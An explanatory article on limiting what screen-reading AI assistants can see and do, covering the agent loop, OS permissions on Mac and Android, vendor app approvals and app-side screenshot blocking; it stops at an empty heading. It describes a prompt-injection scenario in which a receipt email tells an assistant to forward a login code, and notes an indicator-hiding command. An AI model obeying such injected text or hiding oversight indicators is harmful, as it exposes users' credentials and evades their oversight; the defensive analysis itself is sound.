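# Limiting what a screen-reading AI assistant can see and do: permissions, confirmations and sandboxes

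## How an AI assistant reads and operates a screen

A screen-reading AI assistant is an AI system that takes in what a computer's screen shows and, in most products, also clicks and types. Vendors use the term "computer use" for an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, pointer and keyboard, much as a person would. Anthropic has built it into its programming assistant, Claude Code, and OpenAI has built it into a similar product called Codex. Google offers it through an interface that other companies can use to build their own assistants.

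Screen control lets an assistant use programs it could not otherwise operate, because nearly every desktop program has a window, while far fewer have a connection that another program can call directly. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a manual page for Claude Code, describes screen control as the broadest and slowest of the assistant's methods. Claude Code therefore tries it last, after a dedicated connector to the service, a typed command and a browser extension. This leaves screen control for software that the other methods can't reach, such as a hardware control panel or a design tool with no programming interface. OpenAI's *Computer Use* similarly advises Codex users to prefer a structured connection where one exists.

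An assistant's broad access through the screen also makes it difficult to limit. A calendar connector exposes only calendar data, but an assistant that operates the screen can see whatever is displayed and click anything the user could click.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to copy a receipt from an email into an expenses application. The email is open in a mail program, and the expenses application shows an empty form. The user also has two unrelated windows open, one showing a bank website where they are signed in and the other showing a messaging app with a one-time login code. Having all of these open is normal during a working day.

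### The loop

An AI model takes in text and images and returns text, so a separate program has to do the clicking and typing. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a four-step cycle. The program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a stated position, a scroll or some text to type. The program carries out the action. It then sends the model a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for developers who build on Claude, calls this cycle the "agent loop". Anthropic's sample code exits the loop when the model returns an answer with no action, or after ten rounds, a default the developer can change.

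In the receipt example, the first screenshot might show all four windows. The model proposes a click on the email, and the next screenshot shows the receipt at a readable size. The model then proposes a click in the "amount" field of the expenses form. The program clicks, the model supplies the figure to type, and the process continues through to the "submit" button.

Besides a screen position, Google's current models return a stated intent with each action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." The action may also come with a safety decision from a separate Google system, which classifies it as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. The developer's program, not Google's system, has to act on that decision by stopping the action or letting it through.

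Claude models often return several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure. If developers want a person to approve consequential actions, Anthropic tells them to check before each action in the batch, because a single response can complete a multi-step operation. One response could, for example, fill in the amount on a claim and submit it. Anthropic also notes that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without looking at the result.

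The model receives the first screenshot before it has proposed anything. Unless something removes the messaging window from the capture, that screenshot includes the login code, and no rule about actions, however strict, can keep it out. The code may also remain in the model's input, because a loop that keeps its history resends the old screenshots with every request, at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens each (tokens are the units in which models take in text and images). For its newest models, Anthropic advises developers against deleting earlier screenshots, since deletion invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after them.

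### Coordinates, lost detail and the accessibility tree

The model and the program need a common way to name a place on the screen. Google's interface uses a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the display, and the program converts:

horizontal pixel = x ÷ 1000 × screen width

vertical pixel = y ÷ 1000 × screen height

When coordinates run from 0 to 1000 on each axis, a click at (450, 120) on a 1440 by 900 pixel screen lands at pixel (648, 108), since 0.45 × 1440 = 648 and 0.12 × 900 = 108.

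Anthropic's developer tool has the model give positions in the pixels of the screenshot it received, not on a fixed grid, so a program that shrinks the screenshot must enlarge the coordinates by the same factor. In Anthropic's worked code, a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels exceeds the image size limit, so the program scales the screenshot by about 0.88, to 1330 by 864. If the model places a click at (500, 300), the program must move it to about (568, 341) on the real screen. If the developer forgets this conversion, clicks consistently miss in one direction. With Google's grid, the same mistake would put the click at (450, 120), 198 pixels to the left of its target, where a crowded desktop may well have a different button.

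A coordinate-based click command contains only a pair of numbers, such as (648, 108), which don't identify the button or the application being clicked. This makes it harder to enforce safety rules. To forbid an action such as transferring money, a developer has to work out what is at those coordinates at the moment of the click or rely on the model's own description of the intended action.

Shrinking also destroys detail. Claude Code captures the screen of a 16-inch MacBook Pro at 3456 by 2234 pixels and reduces the image to roughly 1372 by 887, about a sixth as many pixels. Each side shrinks by a factor of about 2.5, so a letter 20 pixels tall in the capture is 8 pixels tall in the image that reaches the model. At that size, a decimal point on a receipt or the small print in a warning dialog can vanish. Claude Code has no setting for the target size, and Anthropic suggests enlarging the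 text in the application itself. The developer tool has a better remedy, a "zoom" action with which the model requests one region of the display at full resolution. Shrinking is therefore not a reliable way to keep small text private.

An AI assistant can also read a screen through the accessibility tree, the operating system's structured list of on-screen elements. The tree exists for assistive technology, such as the screen readers that speak a display aloud to blind users. An entry for a button typically gives its type, label and position, and whether it is active. The assistant therefore receives "button, Submit" instead of the patch of coloured pixels it would get from a screenshot. The text is exact whatever its size on screen, and a program can check the label before it presses anything.

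The quality of the tree depends on how well the developers built the application. A well-built form appears in full, while a drawing canvas or a game may appear as a single unlabelled rectangle. The tree can also contain text that is not currently visible, such as the part of a page that has scrolled out of view, so an assistant that reads it may take in more than the user sees. Screenshots, by contrast, work with any program that draws on the display. They contain only what the display shows, but that can include material irrelevant to the task.

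### Permission to look and permission to act

On a Mac, a program needs the user's consent to see the screen and to control it. Claude Code and Codex both ask for Screen Recording, which lets the assistant see the screen, and Accessibility, which lets it click and type. According to Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*, the user sets Screen Recording separately for each program, and whatever a third party collects that way falls under that party's own privacy policy. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that a program with Accessibility access also gains access to the user's contacts, calendar and other information.

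Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* explains that the system asks for the user's permission because accessibility and automation features could otherwise circumvent its other protections. For example, a program that isn't allowed to open a folder could click on the folder in another program that is allowed to open it.

Remote technical support software shows the difference between permission to look and permission to act. According to N-able's *Configure macOS for Take Control sessions*, a technician can control the distant Mac when the Accessibility setting is on, but can only observe when it is off. The same difference separates AI assistants that only look from those that act. Permission to look does not let a program click, but a program with permission to act can usually see a great deal as well, because the Accessibility permission also gives it access to the accessibility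 tree.

Apple has recently acknowledged this in how it names its settings. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* (dmccluskey, 2026), a thread begun in August on a forum for Mac administrators, one administrator suspected that a setting called "Device Control and Data Access" had replaced the old Accessibility setting. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) relays Apple's description of what a program with that access can do in macOS 27.2, which includes "record your screen, control any app on your Mac, and more". In a test version of macOS 27.3, from November 2026, Apple divides the setting. "Accessibility" becomes a category for assistive technology alone. Programs that control other programs, as an AI assistant does, move to "System and App Protection Override", where the user can name the applications concerned. In a notice to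 developers, reproduced in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026), Apple warns that access of this kind "puts all of the data on their Mac at risk". Permissions that users granted earlier stay in force, so an assistant that already had full access keeps it.

Some products can look at the screen but are limited in how they act on it. Apple's Siri AI, released in September 2026, answers questions about what is on the screen and can act on it through actions that applications make available, for example by adding a sports team's home games to the calendar. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the reviewer Federico Viticci, who regretted that Siri AI has no "agent mode" but found that it could do things with applications that outside assistants could not. The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, reported in October that a related feature, Ask Siri, receives text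 from the active window to help it resolve ambiguous questions. Claude Code's control of the desktop depends on the application. It can look at browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, can click but not type in programmers' tools, and has full control of most other applications that the user approves.

An assistant that can view the screen but not act on it is safer to use on a bank page, because it cannot move money. The restriction does not protect a login code, because the harm is somebody else learning the code, and that begins with the screenshot.

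### Ambient authority and prompt injection

In the receipt example, the assistant can make bank transfers simply because it works inside the user's signed-in session with the bank. No one decided to give it that ability. The computer security term for this kind of power is ambient authority. The bank may be unable to distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. OpenAI tells Codex users to review what the assistant does on websites as if they were doing it themselves, because sites may treat its clicks and form submissions as coming from their account.

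The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Copying the receipt requires reading one email and writing to one form, but ambient authority gives the assistant access to the entire mailbox, the ability to send mail from it, the bank account and the login code. OpenAI advises users to give Codex one application or flow at a time and to keep sensitive applications closed. This is a manual form of least privilege, and it works as long as the user remembers to do it.

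The rule is hard to apply because it is not always clear at the start what a task will need. The receipt may turn out to be an attachment that opens in a different program. The expenses application may sign the user out and ask for a login code, and the assistant will then need the messaging window, which until that point had only been a risk. A narrow scope set at the start will block some legitimate work, and one broad enough to avoid this will include things the task never uses. Much of the disagreement over how to limit these assistants is about who should set the scope, and when.

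Excess access matters more because assistants sometimes do things their users didn't ask for. They make mistakes, and Anthropic lists wrong coordinates and unexpected actions among Claude's. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an assistant follows text or images in the material it reads as if they were the user's instructions. The loop creates this weakness because it gives the model both the user's request and the screenshot as input, and the screenshot is full of words that other people wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands in a webpage or an image even when they conflict with the user's.

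The receipt is itself such material, since a merchant, or someone posing as one, wrote the email. If it contained an instruction for AI assistants to forward the most recent login code, the model would receive that instruction in the same image as the total to be copied. An assistant confined to the email and the form would have no code to forward, but one with the user's full ambient authority would have the code on screen and a mail program to send it with.

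### Where a limit can sit

The operating system is the outermost place to limit an assistant on an ordinary computer. It controls whether a program can capture the display or send clicks at all. Because this control sits outside the assistant, a model that follows an injected instruction still has only the access the system allows. But these permissions are coarse, and a plain permission to click covers both the "submit" button in an expenses form and the "transfer" button at a bank. A sandbox, an environment whose limits are enforced from outside the program running in it, goes further by changing what is there to click on. One common kind is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files that runs inside a real one. Google and Anthropic both tell developers to run the loop in an isolated environment like this. Claude Code's screen control runs on the user's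 actual desktop instead, and Anthropic warns users of the difference.

The assistant's own software, which takes the screenshots and performs the clicks, can leave a window out of the image or refuse to carry out an action. Claude Code omits its own terminal window (where the user types commands) from every screenshot, so that text there cannot feed back into the model. It also reserves the Escape key as an emergency stop and intercepts the key press, so that an injected instruction cannot use the key to dismiss a dialog. OpenAI bars Codex from approving the Mac's own security prompts and from operating terminal programs or Codex itself, either of which could offer a way around its security rules. These limits can be precise, but the user has to trust the vendor's code, and they cover only what passes through this software, so an assistant that can also run typed commands has another way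 to reach the same files.

The model is a third place to set limits. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injected instructions and adds classifiers, automatic filters that scan each screenshot for them. When a classifier flags something, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Google offers a comparable scan that blocks execution, but developers have to switch it on. Limits in the model can take account of meaning, which a permission setting cannot. For example, the model can spot a suspicious demand for a login code in an email, which a pair of coordinates would not reveal. But the model is also what an injection acts on, and how often the defence fails has to be measured. Anthropic tells developers to keep their other precautions even with the classifiers running.

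Finally, the application being watched can limit what the assistant sees. A bank's developers know which of their pages are sensitive, and Windows and Android let developers mark a window so that it appears blank in screen captures. The mark works whichever assistant the user has installed and whatever permissions they have granted, even if they want the assistant to read the page.

There are five views on which of these should be the main place to limit the assistant. The first is that the user should grant access one application at a time, opening the mail program and the expenses form to the assistant but not the bank or the messages. The second is that application makers should be able to keep assistants out, whatever the user has allowed. The third accepts wider access but requires a person to confirm every consequential action, such as submitting the claim, before it runs. The fourth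 is that the assistant should work in a separate environment without the bank session or the login code. The fifth is that software should compare each proposed action with the user's task, in this case copying a receipt, and block any action the task does not require.

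## The view that access should be granted one application at a time

On this view, the user grants an assistant access to applications one at a time, and the assistant has no access to anything else. An assistant's access scope is the set of applications, folders or sites that the user allows it to see or operate. For the receipt, the scope would contain the mail program and the expenses application but not the bank or the messaging app. An instruction hidden in the merchant's email could not add either of those to the scope.

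Granting access by application is appealing partly because people already think in applications. Most users can say whether copying a receipt requires access to their messages, even though few could say what an accessibility tree exposes. A scope also limits what the assistant sees, so it can protect the login code without depending on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its desktop assistant, says that Claude is trained to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but tells users not to treat that training as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications. Anthropic is well placed to know how reliable the training is, so its advice supports limiting access.

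Apple and Google enforce scopes of this kind in the operating system, while Anthropic and OpenAI enforce theirs in the software that runs the assistant. How far a user can rely on a scope depends a good deal on where it is enforced.

### Apple's change to the Mac's permissions

Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets a program read almost everything stored on a Mac. It exists so that backup software can work. On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten the permission because of AI agents. Always-on assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots had by then prompted privacy concerns, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces 'Full Disk Access' Changes on macOS Due to AI Agents* (2026). In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) quotes Apple's explanation that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and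 browsing history without users fully understanding it, and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous.

The journalist Jason Aten had already written in *Inc.* about Muse uploading Aten's Messages database. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, argues that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access for Muse, though Aten has not acknowledged doing so. If Heer is right, the Mac's protections worked as designed and the upload still came as a surprise, which is roughly Apple's complaint about the old permission.

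The permission that screen-reading assistants use was just as broad. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" covered recording the screen, controlling every application, reading and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard and tracking websites. A user who wanted an assistant to copy a receipt had to grant all of this access or none of it.

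Apple split the permission into two options on 16 November, in the second beta (test version) of macOS 27.3, which puts AI assistants under "System & App Protection Override". Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, explains that after adding a program to the list, the user can click "Choose Apps" and pick the applications it may control. Hackett repeats the example of a program that may use Mail but not Messages. The second option, "Override System Protections", gives a program access to the whole machine. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, quotes Apple's warning that a program with this fuller access can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke.

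Full Disk Access now offers a similar choice between particular folders and the entire disk. Tsai found that the default button is "Choose Folders". A user who wants to grant everything has to click a red "OK" for each type of data, click another button, and then enter a password. Heer counted three red buttons, one of them for a warning that the program could browse as the user, including in their bank and medical accounts. The override also makes the user acknowledge that the program can control the Mac and monitor everything they do. Granting access to particular folders is therefore quicker than granting access to the entire disk, which was previously the only option.

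Two other additions apply after the user has agreed. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that users can make a program ask each time it needs access, and that an indicator appears in the menu bar whenever one program controls another through the override. The indicator could show a user that an assistant they thought had finished is still working. Early testers disliked it because it also appears for ordinary utilities that arrange windows, and there was no setting to dismiss it. Within a day someone had found a typed command that hides it. An assistant able to run commands could presumably hide it too, so the indicator is more useful for informing attentive users than for restraining a misbehaving program.

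Apple makes exceptions for backup software and assistive technology. Their developers can apply for an entitlement, a marker that Apple authorises for a particular program, which gives new users of that program the simpler approval that existed before 27.3. Pogorelec adds that programs Apple already knows keep their old behaviour for now without an entitlement. Apple may find the assistive technology category hard to police, since an AI assistant that reads the screen and clicks for a blind user is also an automation tool.

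The largest exception is that earlier permissions stay in force. Someone who gave an assistant full control in the summer will be offered the new choices only if they think to remove that permission and start again.

As of 7 December 2026, Apple had not released macOS 27.3 to the public, so anyone outside the test programmes still had the single switch. Public testers received a third beta on 1 December, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). Developers received a release candidate on 7 December, which MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026) describes as the final version if no more bugs appear.

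### Objections from Mac developers

Tsai, who sells Mac applications, accepts the aim of narrower permissions but has doubts about how Apple carried it out. In October Tsai had complained that Full Disk Access was all or nothing. A spam filter needs the user's mail but not their browsing history, and some customers will reasonably refuse a filter that asks for both. The November beta let users choose folders, but programs could not request the ones they needed or find out which ones the user had chosen, so each developer had to write instructions sending the user into System Settings. Apple advised users who were unsure what to choose to contact the program's developer, which for an AI assistant means asking the vendor how tightly to restrict its own product.

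A later beta partly addresses this for files. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, describes Private Folders, a feature that lets a program request access to specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. The feature also shows users how many emails they could be exposing, according to AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026). The count helps users judge whether a task justifies the access, since copying one receipt hardly justifies opening thousands of messages.

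Tsai also asked for a way to let a program read data without letting it change anything, but the November beta did not offer one. Tsai would share data more readily with a program that could not damage it, and had hoped that the split would separate reading from controlling. The Accessibility screen still describes programs as able to control applications as if they were the user. In the receipt task, the assistant needs only to read one email, but a user who lets it control Mail has also allowed it to send email.

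More choices also mean more combinations for developers to support. Kevin Grant, whom Tsai quotes, found the new settings maddening to test, and doubted that programs would handle every combination of permissions or that users would understand what each one implied. A user who can allow or refuse each of ten applications has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible scopes to choose from, which supports the first doubt, since an assistant may have to work within any of them. Grant would prefer the program to work out the few combinations it can use and present those. That would make the scopes more workable, but the vendor would then make the initial selection of what to include.

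The prompts inconvenience some users without benefiting them. The developer Peter Steinberger had wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work on a Mac without constant supervision. Steinberger complained that with the beta, even a Mac with no data on it could not build iPhone applications unattended. The permission system applies the same restrictions to that Mac as to one that holds bank records and family photographs.

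The objection about competition is harder to dismiss. Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that Apple benefits from discouraging access for outside assistants, because its own Siri AI has comparable access to data without going through the same approvals or appearing in the same list. Heer worries that people will choose the built-in assistant to avoid the frightening dialogs. Viticci thinks the opposite may happen: people who distrust Meta or OpenAI may become more willing to install their assistants once they can confine them, provided the companies support the new settings. Neither prediction can be tested until the public has the software. Either way, the exemption weakens Apple's case that users should decide what an assistant can reach, because they get less say over the one that comes with the computer.

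On a Mac that an employer manages, someone other than the user may decide which programs get access. Administrators could once remotely grant a program the Accessibility permission through a configuration profile. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple support engineer quotes documentation showing that macOS 27.0 removed this ability and moved such settings to Apple's newer management system. A developer replied that the change caused their users a lot of friction.

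### Android's background display

Google separates the assistant from the rest of the device more than Apple does, but only for a small class of assistants. Google's *Android Computer Control*, a guide for developers, describes a framework for AI assistants that a phone's manufacturer installs before sale. Android reserves the required permission, which it classes as privileged, for software built into the system, so users cannot grant it to an assistant downloaded from an app store. This puts independent assistants at a greater disadvantage than on the Mac, where they can at least ask for permission.

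An assistant first requests a session for up to six target applications. Android itself then shows a dialog where the user allows or refuses the automation of those applications. If the user agrees, Android runs them on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory, much as a phone casts an application to a television. The assistant can then open each target, capture what the display shows, and simulate taps, swipes and typing. It works through the applications one after another, and Android allows only one active session at a time. The assistant can hand control to the user for a step such as confirming a payment, and the user can also ask to take over.

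The virtual display avoids the problem of the login code. On an ordinary desktop, the assistant captures a screen it shares with the user, so something has to filter out the windows the assistant should not see. Android starts with an empty display and adds only the target applications. If the user approved a mail application and an expenses application, the messaging app would never appear on the display the assistant captures, so no filter would have to recognise and remove it.

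The cap of six offers limited protection, because an assistant could still request mail, messages, a bank, a browser, photographs and a password manager, which together hold most of what a thief would want. The cap does stop an assistant from requesting the entire phone at once, and it keeps the request short enough to read. The dialog protects the user more, because the user can refuse a banking application that a receipt task does not need.

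Inside each target application, the assistant has the user's normal access. Google explains that the applications run with their existing local data, which makes the framework useful. An assistant can reorder last week's groceries because the grocery application is already signed in and has the order saved. The virtual display separates applications from one another, but it does not reduce the assistant's ambient authority within an approved one. Developers don't have to change their applications for an assistant to operate them, so the scope covers old and obscure software as well as new.

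### Claude's approvals and tiers

When Anthropic's Claude Code first needs an application, a prompt in the user's terminal names it, lists any extra permissions, such as clipboard access, and gives the number of other applications that Claude Code will hide while it works. The user can deny access or allow it until the session ends. Claude Code can request access to several applications at once.

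Asking for access when it is needed makes least privilege easier to apply, since nobody knows at the start what a task will require. If the receipt turns out to be an attachment that opens in a separate viewer, Claude Code asks for the viewer at that point, so the user does not have to predict the need or grant wide access just in case. However, the model making the request has been reading other people's text, and a malicious email could lead Claude to ask for the messaging app. The protection would then depend on the user noticing that the receipt task should not require that app.

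The desktop version of Claude has a blocklist for this situation. Claude automatically refuses requests to use any application the user has put on the list, so the user can rule out the messaging app in advance, without the pressure of a half-finished task. The terminal version does not have a blocklist yet.

Some applications can reach the rest of the computer, so approving one of them can grant as much access as approving many ordinary applications. Anthropic attaches a warning to these. The prompt describes terminals and programmers' tools as equivalent to shell access, the ability to run typed commands. It describes Finder, the Mac's file manager, as able to read or write any file, and System Settings as able to change the system's settings. Claude Code can still use these applications if the user approves, because a task may need them.

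Approving an application does not always give Claude full control of it. Browsers are view-only, while terminals and programmers' tools are click-only, and the two limits guard against different harms. Claude cannot type a new command in a terminal, although it might still start something by clicking a button. In a browser, Claude could read the bank balance in the receipt example but could not press "transfer". It also could not fill in an expenses form on a web page without its browser extension, which has separate controls.

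Anthropic's documents conflict over trading platforms. The manual for Claude Code puts them in the view-only tier with browsers, while the help page for the desktop application lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications among those that Claude blocks by default. The two products might differ, since only the desktop version has a blocklist, or the view-only tier might apply once a user lifts the block. Neither explanation is certain, because Anthropic describes the products as sharing one engine and refers terminal users to the desktop documentation for the full set of tiers. Under either explanation, Claude should not be able to place a trade through the screen by default, but it may be able to read the user's holdings. Desktop users who want to prevent this can add the platform to the blocklist, and terminal users can deny Claude's request for access when it appears.

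Claude Code also hides the windows of other applications while it works and restores them when it finishes its turn. This keeps the login code out of the screenshot and prevents a misplaced click from landing in the bank's window. On recent Macs, the desktop version instead works in background windows by default, leaving the pointer and keyboard to the user. It prompts the user the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen. Anthropic still advises users to close sensitive files and applications first, because Claude can see whatever is visible on the screen or in the applications they have approved.

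Finally, only one session can use the computer at a time. It keeps control until it exits, even if its task is done, and any second session gets an error. Without this restriction, two sessions with different approvals would move windows on the same desktop, and a window opened for one could appear in the other's screenshot.

### Codex and permanent approval

OpenAI distinguishes the system's permissions from Codex's own more explicitly than Anthropic does for its assistant. The Mac's two permissions cover applications in general. Codex then asks the user before it uses a particular application, and OpenAI states that Codex can see and act only in the applications the user allows.

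The user can also choose "Always allow", after which Codex uses that application in future tasks without asking. OpenAI recommends this only for applications the user trusts Codex to operate automatically, and the user can later remove them from a list in the settings. Convenience is a fair reason for the option. An employee who files receipts every Friday gains little from approving the same expenses application each time, and may stop reading the prompt.

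Permanent approvals accumulate, however. Suppose a user permanently approves the mail program for receipts, the messaging app for arranging a meeting and a browser for checking train times. When the user next asks Codex to copy a receipt, it can use all three without further approval. Session-based approvals avoid this by making the user approve apps again in each session, which means more prompts.

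Whatever the user allows, OpenAI denies Codex access to terminal programs and security prompts, and Codex cannot authenticate as an administrator. These exclusions keep Codex from expanding its own access. If it could click "Allow" on a Mac permission dialog, for example, it could approve new permissions for itself. OpenAI is stricter about terminals than Anthropic, which at least lets Claude click in them.

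Application approvals cover only some of what Codex does. Codex can also read files, edit them and run commands, and a separate sandbox and approval settings control those actions. If a user refuses to let Codex operate the mail program, a command might still be able to read the same messages from the disk, depending on those other settings and on the Mac's file protections.

### Who enforces the scope

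A scope that the operating system enforces binds the assistant's software. A scope that the software keeps for itself holds only while the software works correctly. The difference is easiest to see when both exist. Let S be the set of applications that the operating system allows the assistant's program to control, and V the smaller set to which the program confines the assistant. Then:

reach while the vendor's software works = the applications in both S and V

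reach if the vendor's software fails = S

In the receipt example, V contains the mail program and the expenses application. Under the single switch of macOS 27.2, S contains every application on the Mac. If a bug, a faulty update or an intruder disables the vendor's checks, the assistant can also reach the banking and messaging applications. The Mac doesn't block it, because the user granted that access when they installed the assistant. Under "Choose Apps" in macOS 27.3, the user can restrict S to the same two applications as V. macOS then doesn't allow the assistant to control the banking application, even if the vendor's checks fail.

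A vendor's limit on which applications the assistant can access is still stronger than a model's training. Claude and Codex handle approvals in ordinary program code, so an injected instruction that persuades the model does not change the list of approved applications. But the program that holds the list also has access beyond the approved applications, so the user has to trust that the vendor wrote the check correctly and applied it to every way of accessing the screen.

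A system-enforced scope is effective only if the assistant cannot change it. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a remark that in macOS 27 Apple moved the database of privacy permissions to a protected location, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer change the user's privacy settings. It also includes an observation that macOS 27 blocks the terminal from accessing the Firefox browser's profile folder, which typically holds saved logins and browsing history. This restricts one way an assistant that runs commands might reach data it could not see on the screen.

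Apple's code can also fail. Tsai still hears from customers whose permissions do not work, for example because a program they have added to the Full Disk Access list does not appear there. Most of these faults block access that the user meant to give, which is safer than allowing access the user did not intend. But to fix them, some customers have had to temporarily turn off another of the Mac's core protections and then grant every permission again for every program. Such repairs can reduce the security that the permissions were meant to provide.

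The operating system also has less information than the vendor about what the assistant is doing. For the terminal version of Claude Code, Anthropic tells users with permission trouble to check that their terminal application appears under Screen Recording. The Mac therefore gives the permission to the terminal, and it will generally cover other programs that the user starts from there. macOS does not track Claude sessions, so it cannot withdraw a session's access when the receipt is done. Anthropic's software can, and it can also hide windows for one turn or allow clicks but not typing. "Choose Apps" offers none of these finer limits.

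Another possible problem is that "Choose Apps" limits what an assistant can control but not what it can see. Apple presents it as a choice of applications for a program to control. Claude Code and Codex take screenshots through Screen Recording, a separate permission that the user has granted to the assistant's program as a whole, not for each window. If that arrangement continues in macOS 27.3, the system would stop the assistant from clicking in the messaging app, but the vendor's software would still have to keep the login code out of the screenshots, or the user would have to close the window. Android's virtual display avoids this problem because the system controls both what the assistant sees and what it can touch through the same session.

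The clipboard raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If the user has just copied the login code, hiding the messaging window does not remove the copy on the clipboard. Anthropic treats clipboard access as an extra permission that the user must approve, and OpenAI lists the clipboard among the things Codex can interact with in a target application.

A careful user of macOS 27.3 would do best to set both scopes, selecting the mail program and the expenses application in the Mac's settings and approving the same two in the assistant. The system's scope limits the damage if the vendor's code fails, and the vendor's scope ends with the session. Setting both takes some effort and requires an assistant that still works when the Mac grants only part of the access it requests, which Apple has told developers to prepare for.

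Even when both scopes hold, they divide the computer by application, and private information is not always divided that way. If the expenses form is a web page, the browser that displays it may also be signed in to the bank, and a user who allows full control of the browser has allowed access to both. If the bank sends login codes by email, the mail program that holds the receipt also holds the codes. An injected instruction to forward last month's payslip from the mailbox would also fall within a scope limited to mail and expenses, so stopping it would take some other limit.

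## The view that applications should be able to keep assistants out

On this view, developers should be able to hide their application from an assistant, whatever access the user has granted. They can hide a single screen, such as one that shows a card number, whereas the access a user grants covers the whole application.

The case for blocking assistants is strongest for private messages. If one participant lets an assistant read a chat, it also reads what the others wrote, and they never see a permission dialog. The messaging application's developers can protect everyone in the chat, since their software runs on every participant's device.

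Banks have a different reason to keep assistants out. According to Google's *Secure sensitive activities*, a guide for Android developers, fraud often involves legitimate screen-sharing programs. The victim has agreed to share the screen, so asking for permission does not help, but it does help if the banking application appears blank in the shared picture.

### What each setting blocks

Most settings that hide a window hide it only from screenshots. A window that is blank in the screenshot may still be readable through the accessibility tree and may still respond to simulated clicks.

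Android's secure-window flag, FLAG_SECURE, prevents screenshots of a window and keeps it off displays that Android regards as non-secure, such as a television to which the phone is casting. A November 2022 rule of Google's app store requires applications to respect each other's flags. In *Access FLAG_SECURE from an accessibility service*, a developer quotes the rule and asks how an accessibility service, a program that can read the accessibility tree and tap on the user's behalf, can tell whether a window has the flag. The developer would probably not need to ask if Android already withheld the text of such windows from these services.

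Another Android setting, accessibilityDataSensitive, covers the accessibility tree. Developers can apply it to a single element, such as an account balance. Android then blocks accessibility services from reading or tapping that element unless they have declared themselves tools for people with disabilities. Google's *Enhancing Android security* presents the setting as a defence against malware that reads passwords from the screen and injects touches. An AI assistant that works as an accessibility service uses the same functions, so the setting blocks it too. Google's store rejects programs that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools, and its malware scanner blocks them on users' phones. Revolut, an online bank, had written its own protection against such malware and is gradually replacing it with Google's.

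On Windows, developers can hide a window's contents from screen captures with the SetWindowDisplayAffinity function. One option makes the window appear empty everywhere except on the monitor, and another removes it from captures. Microsoft cautions in its reference page, *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, that this is not a security feature and cannot guarantee strict protection. The second option could also misdirect an assistant's clicks. The screenshot shows whatever lies behind the window, but the window is still on the monitor, so a click aimed at the program behind it would land in the hidden window.

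The Mac's equivalent is a property that marks a window as not for sharing, but developers report that it no longer works dependably, so a bank that relies on it is taking a risk. In July 2025, a developer on the Apple Developer Forums found that ScreenCaptureKit, Apple's current screen-capture system, still captured such windows from macOS 15.4 onwards. In another thread, *ScreenCaptureKit sample initially omits application with NSWindowSharingType NSWindowSharingNone*, a developer found that Apple's QuickTime recorded a marked window immediately, while Apple's own sample program left the window out until the user changed a setting. An Apple engineer asked for a bug report and said that a fix might require changes to Apple's software. In a post under the forums' *ScreenCaptureKit* topic, a third developer reported that the property failed on macOS 26.3.1 and asked whether company administrators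 had any supported alternative.

iPhone developers have even less to work with. In *App Review Guidelines 2.5.1 / 2.5.2*, another forum thread, an Apple engineer states that no public method of preventing screenshots exists. Some developers place private content inside a password field, which iOS leaves out of captures, but the engineer describes this as a side effect that could disappear in any update. iOS does notify an application about a screenshot, though only after saving the picture.

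| Setting | Screenshots | Accessibility tree | Simulated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android secure-window flag | Blocks them | No documented effect | No documented effect |
| Android sensitive-data marking | No documented effect | Blocks services not declared as accessibility tools | Blocks input from the same services |
| Windows display affinity | Blocks them, without a guarantee | No documented effect | No documented effect |
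| macOS sharing property | Unreliable since macOS 15 | No documented effect | No documented effect |

An Android developer who wants to hide a balance completely needs both of Android's settings, because Google lists reading a window's content and taking screenshots as separate abilities that an accessibility service can request. Even both settings may not stop an assistant that the phone's manufacturer has built into the system, because it need not work as an accessibility service.

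Android Computer Control, the framework that runs approved applications on a virtual display, is for built-in assistants of this kind. It is unclear from Google's documentation whether secure windows stay hidden on that display. Google compares the virtual display to casting, which the secure-window flag blocks, so a flagged window might well appear blank. But Google also describes the display as "secure", and the flag only keeps windows off non-secure displays. If the window is blank, the user can take over for that step. Google's guide describes no way for an application's developer to refuse automation, although the assistant's maker may choose to limit which applications it automates.

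### Signal and Microsoft Recall

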